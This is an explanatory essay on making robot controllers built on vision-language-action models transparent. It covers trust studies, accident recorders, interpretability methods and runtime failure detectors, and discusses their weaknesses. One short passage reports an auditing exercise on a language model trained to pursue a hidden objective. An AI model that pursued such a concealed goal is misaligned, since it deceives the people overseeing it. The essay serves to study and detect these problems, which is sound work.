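Experiments on robots' spoken and written explanations often measure trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time when it did.

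*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared explanations of how a robot avoids obstacles. Participants seemed to prefer one version for its completeness and detail, and to find the robot more dependable with it. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference in completeness remained statistically significant.

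Trust can recover without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot moving objects and let them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, watching the robot succeed was enough to restore their confidence. Higher trust makes people safer only if the robot is reliable, but a worker might relax after two good handovers even if nobody has fixed whatever made the arm drop a bracket.

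### One stop, explained from the safety record

Xu and colleagues propose explanations that help a worker decide what to do after a stop. Their main example is a mobile robot carrying a steel beam across a construction site when a forklift blocks its view:

1. The safety controller keeps a record of the people nearby, the robot, the surroundings and the fixed safety limits.
2. The forklift reduces the robot's "visibility confidence" below the minimum. In a similar event, the paper gives a value of 0.52 against a minimum of 0.6.
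3. A rule pairs low visibility with a pause, so the safety controller pauses the robot.
4. The system stores the situation, the action and the limit that triggered it.

If the worker asks why the robot stopped, the system looks up that limit and reports that something is blocking the view. The worker can then wait for the forklift to leave instead of restarting the robot or searching for a fault.

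The worker might also ask, "Why did you stop instead of slowing down?" This is a contrastive question, which asks why the robot did one thing instead of another. To answer it, the system checks slowing down against the safety limits and names the limit it would have violated.

To answer a "what if" question, the system changes the stored situation and reapplies the same limits. When the worker in the example offers to guide the robot past the forklift, the system allows a manual mode if the worker stays within 1 m of the robot, on its right side.

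The example also has gaps that engineers would have to fill. In the event with the 0.52 figure, the robot slows down, but the paper's rules call for a pause, so it is unclear how the system should answer the contrastive question. Elsewhere in the paper, the robot stops when a worker comes within 1.5 m. A worker guiding it from 1 m away would trigger that stop unless the manual mode had a shorter limit, which engineers would have to verify separately.

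Xu and colleagues have demonstrated the design only in a rule-based simulation, without users. The design's main advantage is that the robot's answers cannot loosen a safety limit, however persuasively a worker argues.

### When people trust a robot too much

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots. Participants first saw how the robot behaved in an ordinary task. The researchers then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and participants had to choose whether to follow the robot. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier.

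According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The result seems to depend on the setting. According to the World Economic Forum article, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, says that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. It describes a virtual-reality system that the researchers were developing because live evacuation experiments are difficult to run.

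A worker who has spent months beside the same robot arm is in a different position from someone in a smoky corridor. The worker might have learned the arm's weaknesses or stopped paying attention. The evacuation experiment also tested whether people follow directions, so it shows how readily they defer to a robot under stress, but not how much an explanation adds to that deference.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

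A language model that describes the handover arm's actions from the camera images could be as misleading as a lamp that runs separately from the VLA. It might generate the message "I'm holding still until you have the bracket" because that is what the arm should do in that scene, even though the VLA has already output a chunk of actions that opens the gripper. A worker who believes the message might stop watching the gripper and put their fingers under the bracket.

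Even if the message is wrong only once in 1,000 handovers, a worker who receives 200 brackets per shift will get a misleading message about once every five shifts. The long run of correct messages in between also gives the worker little reason to keep checking.

People readily invent reasons for a robot's behaviour. In the tea experiment, a partly random search generated the erratic motion, but Dragan and colleagues report that participants described the robot as searching, tricking them or following its own agenda. Some also called the legible motion direct or efficient, although it was less efficient than the predictable motion. A false explanation that fits such assumptions would be hard to notice. But the experiment did not include false explanations, so it doesn't show how much danger they would add.

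Xu and colleagues have a good reply for stops. Their system bases its explanation on the same record that the safety controller used to choose the action, so the explanation matches the computation. This holds only if the software that turns the record into a sentence doesn't embellish it.

The reply does not cover the task controller. The safety record can show why the arm stopped near a colleague, but explaining why the VLA swung the arm towards them would require analysing the network's internals.

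An explanation can also describe the computation correctly but be wrong about the world. In the Cruise accident, a faithful explanation would have been that the car was pulling over after a side collision, and someone who relied on it would not have learned that a woman was under the car.

"What if" answers have a similar weakness, because the situation can change after the system gives them. The forklift may move again while the worker walks around it, so the safety controller has to repeat the check before the robot moves.

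### Recording what happened before an accident

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) credits Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka with proposing an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, they want the law to require one in every robot. It would keep a time-stamped log of sensor data, the robot's internal state and its key decisions. They argue that without this log it is more or less impossible to find out what a robot was doing before an accident, and why. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for these recorders, which are also meant to help investigate near misses.

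*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a rugged recorder that keeps only the most recent data by overwriting the old. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. Investigators might be able to reconstruct a collision at the bench from 30 seconds of data, but they would not learn from it that somebody had shrunk the scanner's zone that morning.

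Longer recordings take up a lot of storage if the robot runs on camera images. An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so a camera that supplies ten images a second produces about 5.4 gigabytes an hour, or 108 gigabytes in 20 hours. Ordinary video compression would reduce the storage needed, but the stored images would then differ slightly from those the VLA received.

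Exact inputs could let investigators repeat the robot's decision. With the original images, the same version of the VLA and any random numbers it used, they can run the network again and check whether it outputs the same movement. They can then edit the glare out of an image and see whether the arm still swings sideways. This works only if the manufacturer keeps old versions of the model. The EU's recording requirement concerns safety software, so it probably wouldn't force the manufacturer to keep them.

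This kind of recorder also films the worker all day. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* lists privacy as a question that needs research, along with which data to record, how often, and over what period.

RoboTIPS, a project that developed ethical black boxes, tested one of these recorders in a staged accident with a care robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on 15 July 2022. Five volunteers acted out the accident with a Pepper robot that carried the recorder, and two investigators took part. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes another exercise, in which a volunteer wore a powered frame on the upper body. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and witnesses and examined the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

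These exercises are a sensible way to practise combining a log with what people remember. But Pepper followed a predefined routine, which is much easier to reconstruct than the output of a VLA. A more demanding trial would have two teams investigate the same accidents, with only one team given the recorder's data, and compare how often each found the cause.

### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard for deciding how much information an autonomous system should provide, and to whom. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which treats transparency as measurable and testable. The draft distinguishes five groups: users, bystanders and the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The final standard sets five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according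 to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

Separate transparency levels for different groups are useful because a lamp that warns a passer-by is little help to an investigator, and a worker cannot use 108 gigabytes of images. However, a transparency level is not comparable to a performance level, because a manufacturer could give investigators much better records without making the arm any less likely to hit someone.

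IEEE explains that investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident. They can follow a conventional safety controller's rules one by one, but even a complete log from a vision-language-action (VLA) model contains long lists of numbers. Investigators still have to work out which ones made the robot's arm swing.

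## Looking inside the learned controller

Researchers have several methods for working out why a vision-language-action model swung the handover arm towards a colleague. The least informative methods mark parts of the camera image that may have influenced the movement. In the most informative, researchers change the network's internal numbers and check whether the arm moves differently.

### Heat maps

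A heat map colours the camera image according to how strongly each part influences the controller's output. Engineers can make one by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, or by covering one patch of the image at a time and running the network again. If the map for the swing towards the colleague is brightest over a reflection on the bench, they have reason to suspect glare.

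A convincing heat map may have little to do with what the network learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested popular heat-map methods on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its maps should look very different. Simple gradient maps changed as expected, but some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, which people can easily mistake for the outline of an object the network has recognised.

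In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that some of these failures came from the choice of images and tasks, not from the heat-map methods. In 2020, Akanksha Atrey and colleagues had studied heat maps of controllers that play video games. People had used these maps to support claims about a controller's strategy, for example that it was aiming for a gap in a wall of bricks. When the researchers changed the game to test such claims, the results often did not support them. Heat maps are therefore a reasonable source of ideas to test, but weak evidence by themselves.

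Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of the image influence the arm's movement. A bright patch over the worker's hand could mean that the arm is steering away from the hand or towards it, and both are plausible in a handover.

### Copying the controller into a decision tree

Distillation means training a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a complicated one. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A tree for the handover arm might check whether a hand is within 20 cm, then whether the gripper is moving faster than 0.2 m/s, and brake if both are true. Engineers can read such a tree, and they can formally verify it much more easily than a large network.

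One way to build the tree is to record the original controller's choices and train the tree on them. But a small copying error can move the arm into a position for which the tree has no examples, a problem called distribution shift.

VIPER, an algorithm that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this as follows:

1. Run the original controller, and record each situation and the action it chooses.
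2. Train a tree on these records, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong choice would be costly.
3. Let the tree control the simulated robot, and record the situations it gets into.
4. Look up what the original controller would have done in those situations, add the answers to the records, and train a new tree.
5. Repeat this several times and keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a situation s is:

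w(s) = V(s) − min over actions of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward if the robot takes action a and then follows the original controller. V(s) is the estimated reward if it follows the original controller straight away. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a hand, where braking is worth 10 points and carrying on is worth −90. If the original controller would brake, the weight is 10 − (−90) = 100. In open space, where going left is worth 10 points and going right is worth 9, the weight is only 1. Training the tree therefore puts much more emphasis on the choice beside the hand.

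Bastani and colleagues could prove facts about trees for small tasks, such as a simplified version of the game Pong. These proofs apply only to the tree. If the tree matches the original controller in 99.9% of decisions and the robot makes ten decisions a second, the two differ about once every 100 seconds. The original might do something dangerous at those moments even though the proof about the tree is correct.

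Engineers can avoid this problem by running the tree on the robot instead of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. That works if the inputs are a few measurements, such as the position and speed of a ball. A tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels would be no easier to read than the network.

### Reading the internal activations

As a VLA processes an image, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact about the image from these activations. For example, they could record one layer's activations for thousands of images, half of them with a hand under the gripper, and look for a weighted sum that separates the two halves. If the sum also separates new images correctly, the layer contains information about the hand.

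The information may have no effect on the arm. Imagine a layer with just two activations. The first, h₁, is 1 if a hand is under the gripper and 0 otherwise. The second, h₂, is the distance to the tray in metres. The next layer sets the arm's speed:

speed = 0 × h₁ + 0.8 × h₂

A probe can detect the hand from h₁ with perfect accuracy, yet the arm moves at the same speed whether or not a hand is there. The probe cannot reveal the zero in the formula because it uses only the activations, not what later layers do with them.

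In a real layer, each activation usually mixes many quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, its encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of "features", almost all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to correspond to something a person can name, such as the gripper closing on a black bowl.

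Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs. For a layer with 1,024 activations, the larger version has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a probe, but they still have to name the features. A feature that is active whenever a hand approaches could stand for the hand, the sleeve or the end of the task.

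### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests whether the controller uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same bench with and without a hand under the gripper. They then repeat one run with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, define the effect as a difference:

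effect = M(run with the replacement) − M(run without it)

M can be any measurement of the output. Suppose the arm moves at 0.8 m/s when no hand is present and 0.2 m/s when one is. If researchers copy one group of activations from the run with the hand into the run without it, and the speed drops to 0.3 m/s, the effect is −0.5 m/s. That group carries most of the information that slows the arm. If copying another group leaves the speed at 0.8 m/s, the effect is zero. The same test on h₁ in the two-activation example would show that the controller doesn't use the information in h₁.

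Steering uses the same kind of intervention to change behaviour. An engineer might find a "slow" feature and hold it at a high value whenever somebody stands at the bench.

Both methods can put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself, so the arm's reaction may be an artefact. Researchers check for this by making a random change of the same size. If the arm reacts the same way, the activations they chose do not explain the reaction.

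### Steering a robot with "slow" and "low"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for such controls in two VLAs. Each neuron they examined adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's computation, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. Because these VLAs were built from models that produce text, the researchers could identify the words each list makes more likely. They treated a neuron as a "slow" neuron if words such as "slow" and "slowest" ranked near the top of those words. To steer the robot, they held a small group of these neurons at a fixed value, regardless of what the cameras showed.

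They first tried this with OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, on ten simulated tasks such as putting objects into containers. They ran each setting ten times per task. With the "fast" neurons switched on, the gripper moved about 28% further on average than with the "slow" neurons, though the difference varied widely between settings.

The researchers then tested a 3-billion-weight model, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 arm. They trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, with the arm lifting the toy to a low, medium or high position. All the demonstrations had the same written instruction, so nothing in this training data linked the word "low" to a low movement. Switching on six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten runs. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than switching on those neurons, and switching on six random neurons made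 little difference.

This is good evidence that the "low" neurons can influence the movement. But the "high" neurons produced paths much like the unmodified robot's. Häon and colleagues suggest that the robot's normal path may already have counted as high.

The test of speed on the real arm is less direct. The researchers calculated what the VLA would have done with the "slow" neurons switched on, and the predicted steps were shorter. But the arm carried out only the unmodified actions, so nobody observed a complete movement under "slow" steering. Three of the six neurons in the "slow" group were associated with "safe" instead of "slow", so it is unclear which neurons shortened the predicted steps.

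A "slow" neuron can't replace a monitored speed limit, because steering shifts the arm's typical speed without setting a maximum. A safety controller would still have to catch movements that are too fast. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks. A group that slowed the arm before a software update might have a different effect afterwards.

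### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all in simulation. They wanted to know whether a VLA looks for the object named in its instruction or repeats a movement towards the place where that object used to be. They recorded a VLA's activations during one task and copied them into the same VLA while it faced a different scene with a different instruction.

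The table shows how often the resulting movement resembled the recorded task more than the new one. The first column of figures excludes cases where the movement resembled both tasks about equally.

| Model | Unclear cases left out | Unclear cases included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

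For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. The result is clear for π0.5, and random changes of the same strength in that model gave results close to chance. For the others, the result depends heavily on the model and the counting method.

The researchers repeated the test on a real UR10e arm with π0.5. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. Copied activations made the arm attempt the block task in all 26 runs with the toy instruction, and the toy task in 18 of 26 runs with the block instruction. The arm never switched tasks without copied activations. The researchers then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block.

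Grant and colleagues conclude that these VLAs learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than its 50 out of 50 result makes it seem. The researchers replaced the activations in the last two layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movement, which left little room for the new camera image to correct the movement. In a simulated check that also reused the original random noise, the output matched the recorded action exactly. An arm that replays a recorded action will go to the recorded position. Without the copied activations, the real arm reached for the moved object.

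Ordinary tests are better evidence that π0.5 depends on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues in which moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In Grant and colleagues' own simulations, changing the name of the object in the instruction did not significantly change where the gripper ended up. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs.

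The instruction still had some influence, and it mattered most when the image did not make the goal clear. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91% to about 32% on tasks with different objects, and from 93% to about 6% on tasks where the same scene allowed several goals.

The experiments could also help accident investigators. In the models with separate parts for understanding the scene and generating movement, disturbing the movement part tended to send the arm to the wrong place without hesitation, while disturbing the scene-understanding part tended to make it stall. Grant and colleagues suggest using this pattern to locate faults. Because the researchers introduced these faults on purpose, an investigator should treat the pattern as a lead rather than proof.

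### When the controller represents a person but does not avoid them

Grant and colleagues also trained probes to identify the type of instruction a VLA had received, such as a normal one, an empty one or one containing "don't". The probes were right more than 99% of the time. The activations of π0.5 therefore differed between a request and a prohibition, but the arm still carried out the prohibited task. The probes may have detected only the word "don't" and not its meaning.

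The same could happen with a person. A probe might detect from the VLA's activations that a colleague is beside the bench, but the arm will avoid the colleague only if later layers use this information to move it away. The VLA has learned to move towards hands during handovers, so an accurate representation of a hand could even guide the gripper into it. The represented position also has to be precise and recent enough, and a probe that only detects whether somebody is present would not detect a 20 cm error.

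Models that answer questions about images have a related weakness. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues on "seeing but not believing", in which a model internally detects the relevant part of an image but does not fully use it in its answer.

Researchers disagree about which part of π0.5 is at fault. Grant and colleagues argue that the information is intact and the problem arises later, in the part that generates actions. Suning Huang and colleagues, who observed similar failures on real robots, blame changes in the part that processes images. The 99% result doesn't settle this, because identifying the type of instruction with a probe doesn't show that the VLA has located the object correctly. An engineer fixing the handover arm would need to know which explanation is right, because retraining the action part won't correct a wrong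 position from the image part.

### Which words change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi examined the effect of language more closely in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and altered the instructions by replacing words with synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then used patching to find the layers through which each change affected the predicted movement.

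Reversing a direction or deleting the instruction had strong effects. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it had about as little as using a synonym. If this carries over to real robots, a robot may well hand a bracket to a worker who asks for a scraper when the tray contains only brackets.

In GR00T, reversing a direction changed the activations only slightly overall but had one of the largest effects on the predicted movement. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. This also matters for failure detectors trained on activations.

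The study also tested a popular shortcut. Activation patching needs another run of the network for every group of activations, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward calculation:

estimated effect ≈ (change in the activation) × (slope of M at the starting point)

This works if the output changes smoothly. Suppose instead that the arm moves at 0.8 m/s until a "hand nearby" activation passes 0.5, and at 0.2 m/s after that. At a starting value of 0.1, the slope is zero, so the estimated effect of raising the activation to 0.9 is also zero, but the real effect is −0.6 m/s. A controller that brakes suddenly near people would have this kind of threshold.

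The shortcut's results had a correlation of 0.946 with those of activation patching for GR00T (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is almost none. Anyone who used only the shortcut on π0.5 could have dismissed layers that matter.

Wulff and Cangelosi did not run the VLA on a real or simulated robot. They compared each predicted movement with the original demonstration, so if they changed "left" to "right" in an instruction and the VLA correctly predicted a movement to the right, that would have been scored as a larger error. Their results show that words influence the predicted movement, but not that the VLA interprets them correctly.

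### What it proves to find nothing

Interpretability is most useful when it reveals something dangerous, such as a gripper that opens in response to a blue glove. Engineers can then put gloves of different colours on a dummy hand, and if the gripper drops a bracket, they have a reproducible fault to repair. Ordinary testing might have found the fault, but only if somebody had thought to vary the gloves.

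A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that the VLA has a dangerous dependency of this kind, and their methods would detect it half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 11%, or to about 18% if their methods would detect it one time in ten. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that detection rate for VLAs.

Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, depending on the model. They attribute this to networks storing the same concept in several features. An engineer who removes one "blue glove" feature and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the glove's colour doesn't affect the robot's behaviour.

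Sparse autoencoders also leave things out. In one version, Grant and colleagues averaged the activations over all the steps of a planned movement. The rebuilt activations captured more than 95% of the variation in the averaged ones. But when π0.5 ran on the rebuilt activations, its success rate fell from about 90% to 3%, because the averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. A version that treated each step separately kept success at 81%. Even that version's features left out something the robot needed, and they could leave out a dangerous dependency in the same way.

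The features may also stop being valid when conditions change. In X-VLA's first layer, a sparse autoencoder trained on one simulated environment captured 99% of the variation there but only 34% in another environment with a different robot. Deeper in the network, it captured nothing useful. Inspecting the VLA at the factory where engineers trained it may therefore reveal little about how it will behave at a customer's bench.

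Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting dangerous dependencies in some VLAs and asking teams to find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. This is encouraging, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

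None of the three VLA studies measured harm to people. Their tasks involved toys, blocks and household objects, and the researchers recorded success rates, paths, speeds and prediction errors. A more relevant experiment would give two teams the same faulty handover controller and the same amount of time to find and repair its faults. One team would use interpretability and the other only ordinary tests. The researchers would count how often each repaired robot hit a dummy hand or dropped a bracket on it.

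### Readable controllers from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are readable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The decision tree that copies 99.9% of a network's choices is wrong about the other 0.1%.

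Rudin also disputes that readable models have to perform worse. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as a complicated commercial system did.

The usual reply is that robots face a different kind of problem, because a camera supplies only pixels, while age and previous offences are already meaningful quantities. Engineers can read the program of a conventional handover arm, but nobody has shown that a fully readable controller can handle a disordered tray and a spoken request as well as a VLA can. Rudin's group has built more readable image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these do tasks such as recognising birds, which is easier than handing over a bracket.

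Some designs make only part of the process readable. Grant and colleagues mention CoT-VLA, which generates a picture of the intended next scene before generating the movement. A worker or engineer could inspect the picture but would still have to check that the arm's movement matches it.

For the handover arm, engineers could have the VLA find and carry the bracket while a short program controls its release. The program might open the gripper only after a force sensor in the wrist has measured a steady pull for 0.2 seconds. The colour of the worker's glove could not trigger a release, because colour is not one of the program's inputs. The worker would have to tug at each bracket, which would slow each handover slightly. A force sensor also can't detect which way the sharp edge is facing, so checking that would still depend on a neural network.

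## Detecting failure from the controller's internal signals

Engineers can use a VLA's activations without fully understanding them. If the activations look different when the handover arm is about to fumble a bracket, they can train a small program to recognise the difference and send a stop request. This program, called a failure detector, works much like a probe but runs while the robot is working.

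### How SAFE works

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built a detector that works across many tasks. Most earlier detectors needed separate training for each task, which is impractical for a robot that takes new instructions. The method has four steps:

1. Run the VLA on several tasks and record the activations in its last layer each time it plans a movement. Label each whole run as a success or a failure.
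2. Train a small neural network, the scorer, to turn these activations into a failure score.
3. Use successful runs that were not part of the training to set a threshold for every moment of a run.
4. While the robot works, update the score with each planned movement, and raise an alarm if it crosses the threshold.

One version of the scorer has only two layers and adds up its outputs over time:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

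Here e_t is the list of activations at step t, g is the small network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose each step of a normal handover adds 0.1, so the score is 4 after 40 steps. If the bracket slips after step 30 and every later step adds 0.8, the score at step 40 is 11. The score rises during successful runs too, so the threshold has to change over time.

Another version uses an LSTM, a type of network with a running memory, and outputs a value between 0 and 1 at each step. Both versions take less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of the time the VLAs π0 and π0-FAST need to plan a movement.

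For the real-world test, Gu and colleagues used a Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. They chose 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, pressing a button and putting a knife on a plate, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They trained the scorer on ten tasks and tested it on the other three. They also ran three VLAs in simulation, mostly on long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

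Failed LIBERO runs always last until the time limit, so a detector that only counted the seconds would have looked perfect. The researchers avoided this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length.

Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one (ROC-AUC). Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for the two-layer scorer.

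| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (average of four benchmarks) | 81% | 78% |
| Real Franka arm | 87% | 64% |

For a robot that takes new instructions, the 64% is the most relevant result, and it is closer to guessing than to perfect detection. The best alternative method reached 60%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

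People watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have intervened, and SAFE often raised the alarm earlier. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm has barely moved by then, so the scorer may be detecting scenes that the VLA usually gets wrong rather than a mistake in progress. Such an early warning is still useful because it leaves plenty of time to stop. In Gu and colleagues' real-robot examples, however, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. They report average detection times as fractions of a run, not in seconds, so it is hard to tell whether a worker would have had time to move out of the way.

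### Conformal prediction

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that turns past examples into a limit with a known error rate. In its simplest form, engineers take the highest score from each of n successful runs and sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 runs and an α of 5%, k is 95. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. A 5% level needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer, k is larger than n and there is no score to use as the threshold.

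SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during the run. It is μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t and h_t is a margin. The method makes the margin wide enough that:

P(s_t < μ_t + h_t at every moment, if the run succeeds) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee applies only to runs that succeed. If the handover arm completes 1,000 successful runs at a 5% level, the detector will falsely stop about 50 of them on average. If another 100 runs fail, the guarantee doesn't limit how many of those failures the detector misses, because engineers set the threshold without using any failed runs. The table compares three imaginary scorers.

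| Scorer | False stops in 1,000 successful runs | Missed failures in 100 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | about 50 | 10 |
| Poor | about 50 | 60 |
| Outputs random numbers | about 50 | 95 |

All three meet the guarantee, including the one that uses no information from the robot. A buyer could easily take "95% confidence" in a brochure to mean that the detector catches 95% of failures.

Engineers could instead limit missed failures by calibrating on failed runs. By the same ranking argument, keeping misses below 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 failed runs that resemble future failures. Engineers can feasibly collect that many runs in which a robot drops a toy, but not that many representative runs in which it injures someone.

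Even the limit on false alarms depends on the detector being calibrated under the same conditions in which it is used. When Gu and colleagues calibrated their detector on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

### Detectors that followed SAFE

Researchers published several successors in 2026, each aimed at a different weakness.

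SAFE's threshold may no longer fit if somebody puts a toolbox on the bench or words the request differently. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this distribution shift by rerunning the VLA with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, then adding these runs to the data used to train the scorer and set the threshold.

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in both simulated and real tests, but the absolute results were poor. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For π0 on a real arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, while a rule that calls every run a failure would have scored 0.73. That rule is not a serious alternative, because a robot that followed it would never do any work, but the low scores imply that both detectors missed many failures.

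The calibration data for that robot included only 14 successful runs under ordinary conditions and 9 under altered ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change and may still do badly with changes they did not include.

Another weakness is that SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. If the arm picks up a bracket correctly and then drops it, the scorer learns to treat the good grasp as a sign of trouble. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead trains the scorer to recognise when failure begins. It first creates rough labels from the VLA's planned movements, treating contradictory, frozen or unusually large movements as suspicious. A person then marks when failure began in the runs whose scores are least certain. This requires detailed labels for only 15% of the runs from familiar tasks.

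For π0, a scorer trained only on the rough labels did worse than guessing. A likely reason is that π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans stay consistent even though it makes no progress.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds failure signals within runs without anyone having to mark them. The training method rewards the scorer if the highest score in a failed run is well above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in score during a failed run and rewards a higher average score after that point than before it. The scorer can therefore learn, for example, that a grasp was fine and the drop after it was not, even though the whole run is labelled only "failed". The scorer took about 0.001 s per step, compared with 2.3 s for a vision-language model that judged the camera images, and was more accurate.

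All three of these detectors learn from failed runs, which are costly to collect and can be dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid them by combining two signals that need no examples of failure. One measures how far the activations f are from their average μ in the VLA's training data:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much each activation normally varies and how the activations vary together. If a single activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average, so the squared distance is 9.

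The other signal measures whether successive plans agree. If one chunk puts the gripper 30 cm from the tray half a second from now and the next puts it 20 cm away at that same moment, the VLA has changed its plan. The detector gives the disagreement more weight when the arm is moving slowly, and averages it over time because a single change of plan may be harmless. The alarm goes off if either signal crosses its threshold.

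Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two VLAs. The distance signal tended to do better when the robot kept retrying an action, and the agreement signal when the robot moved jerkily. Combining them was more reliable across tasks than using either alone, though not the best on every task. The combination can still miss failures in which nothing looks unusual, such as when the VLA confidently ignores an instruction.

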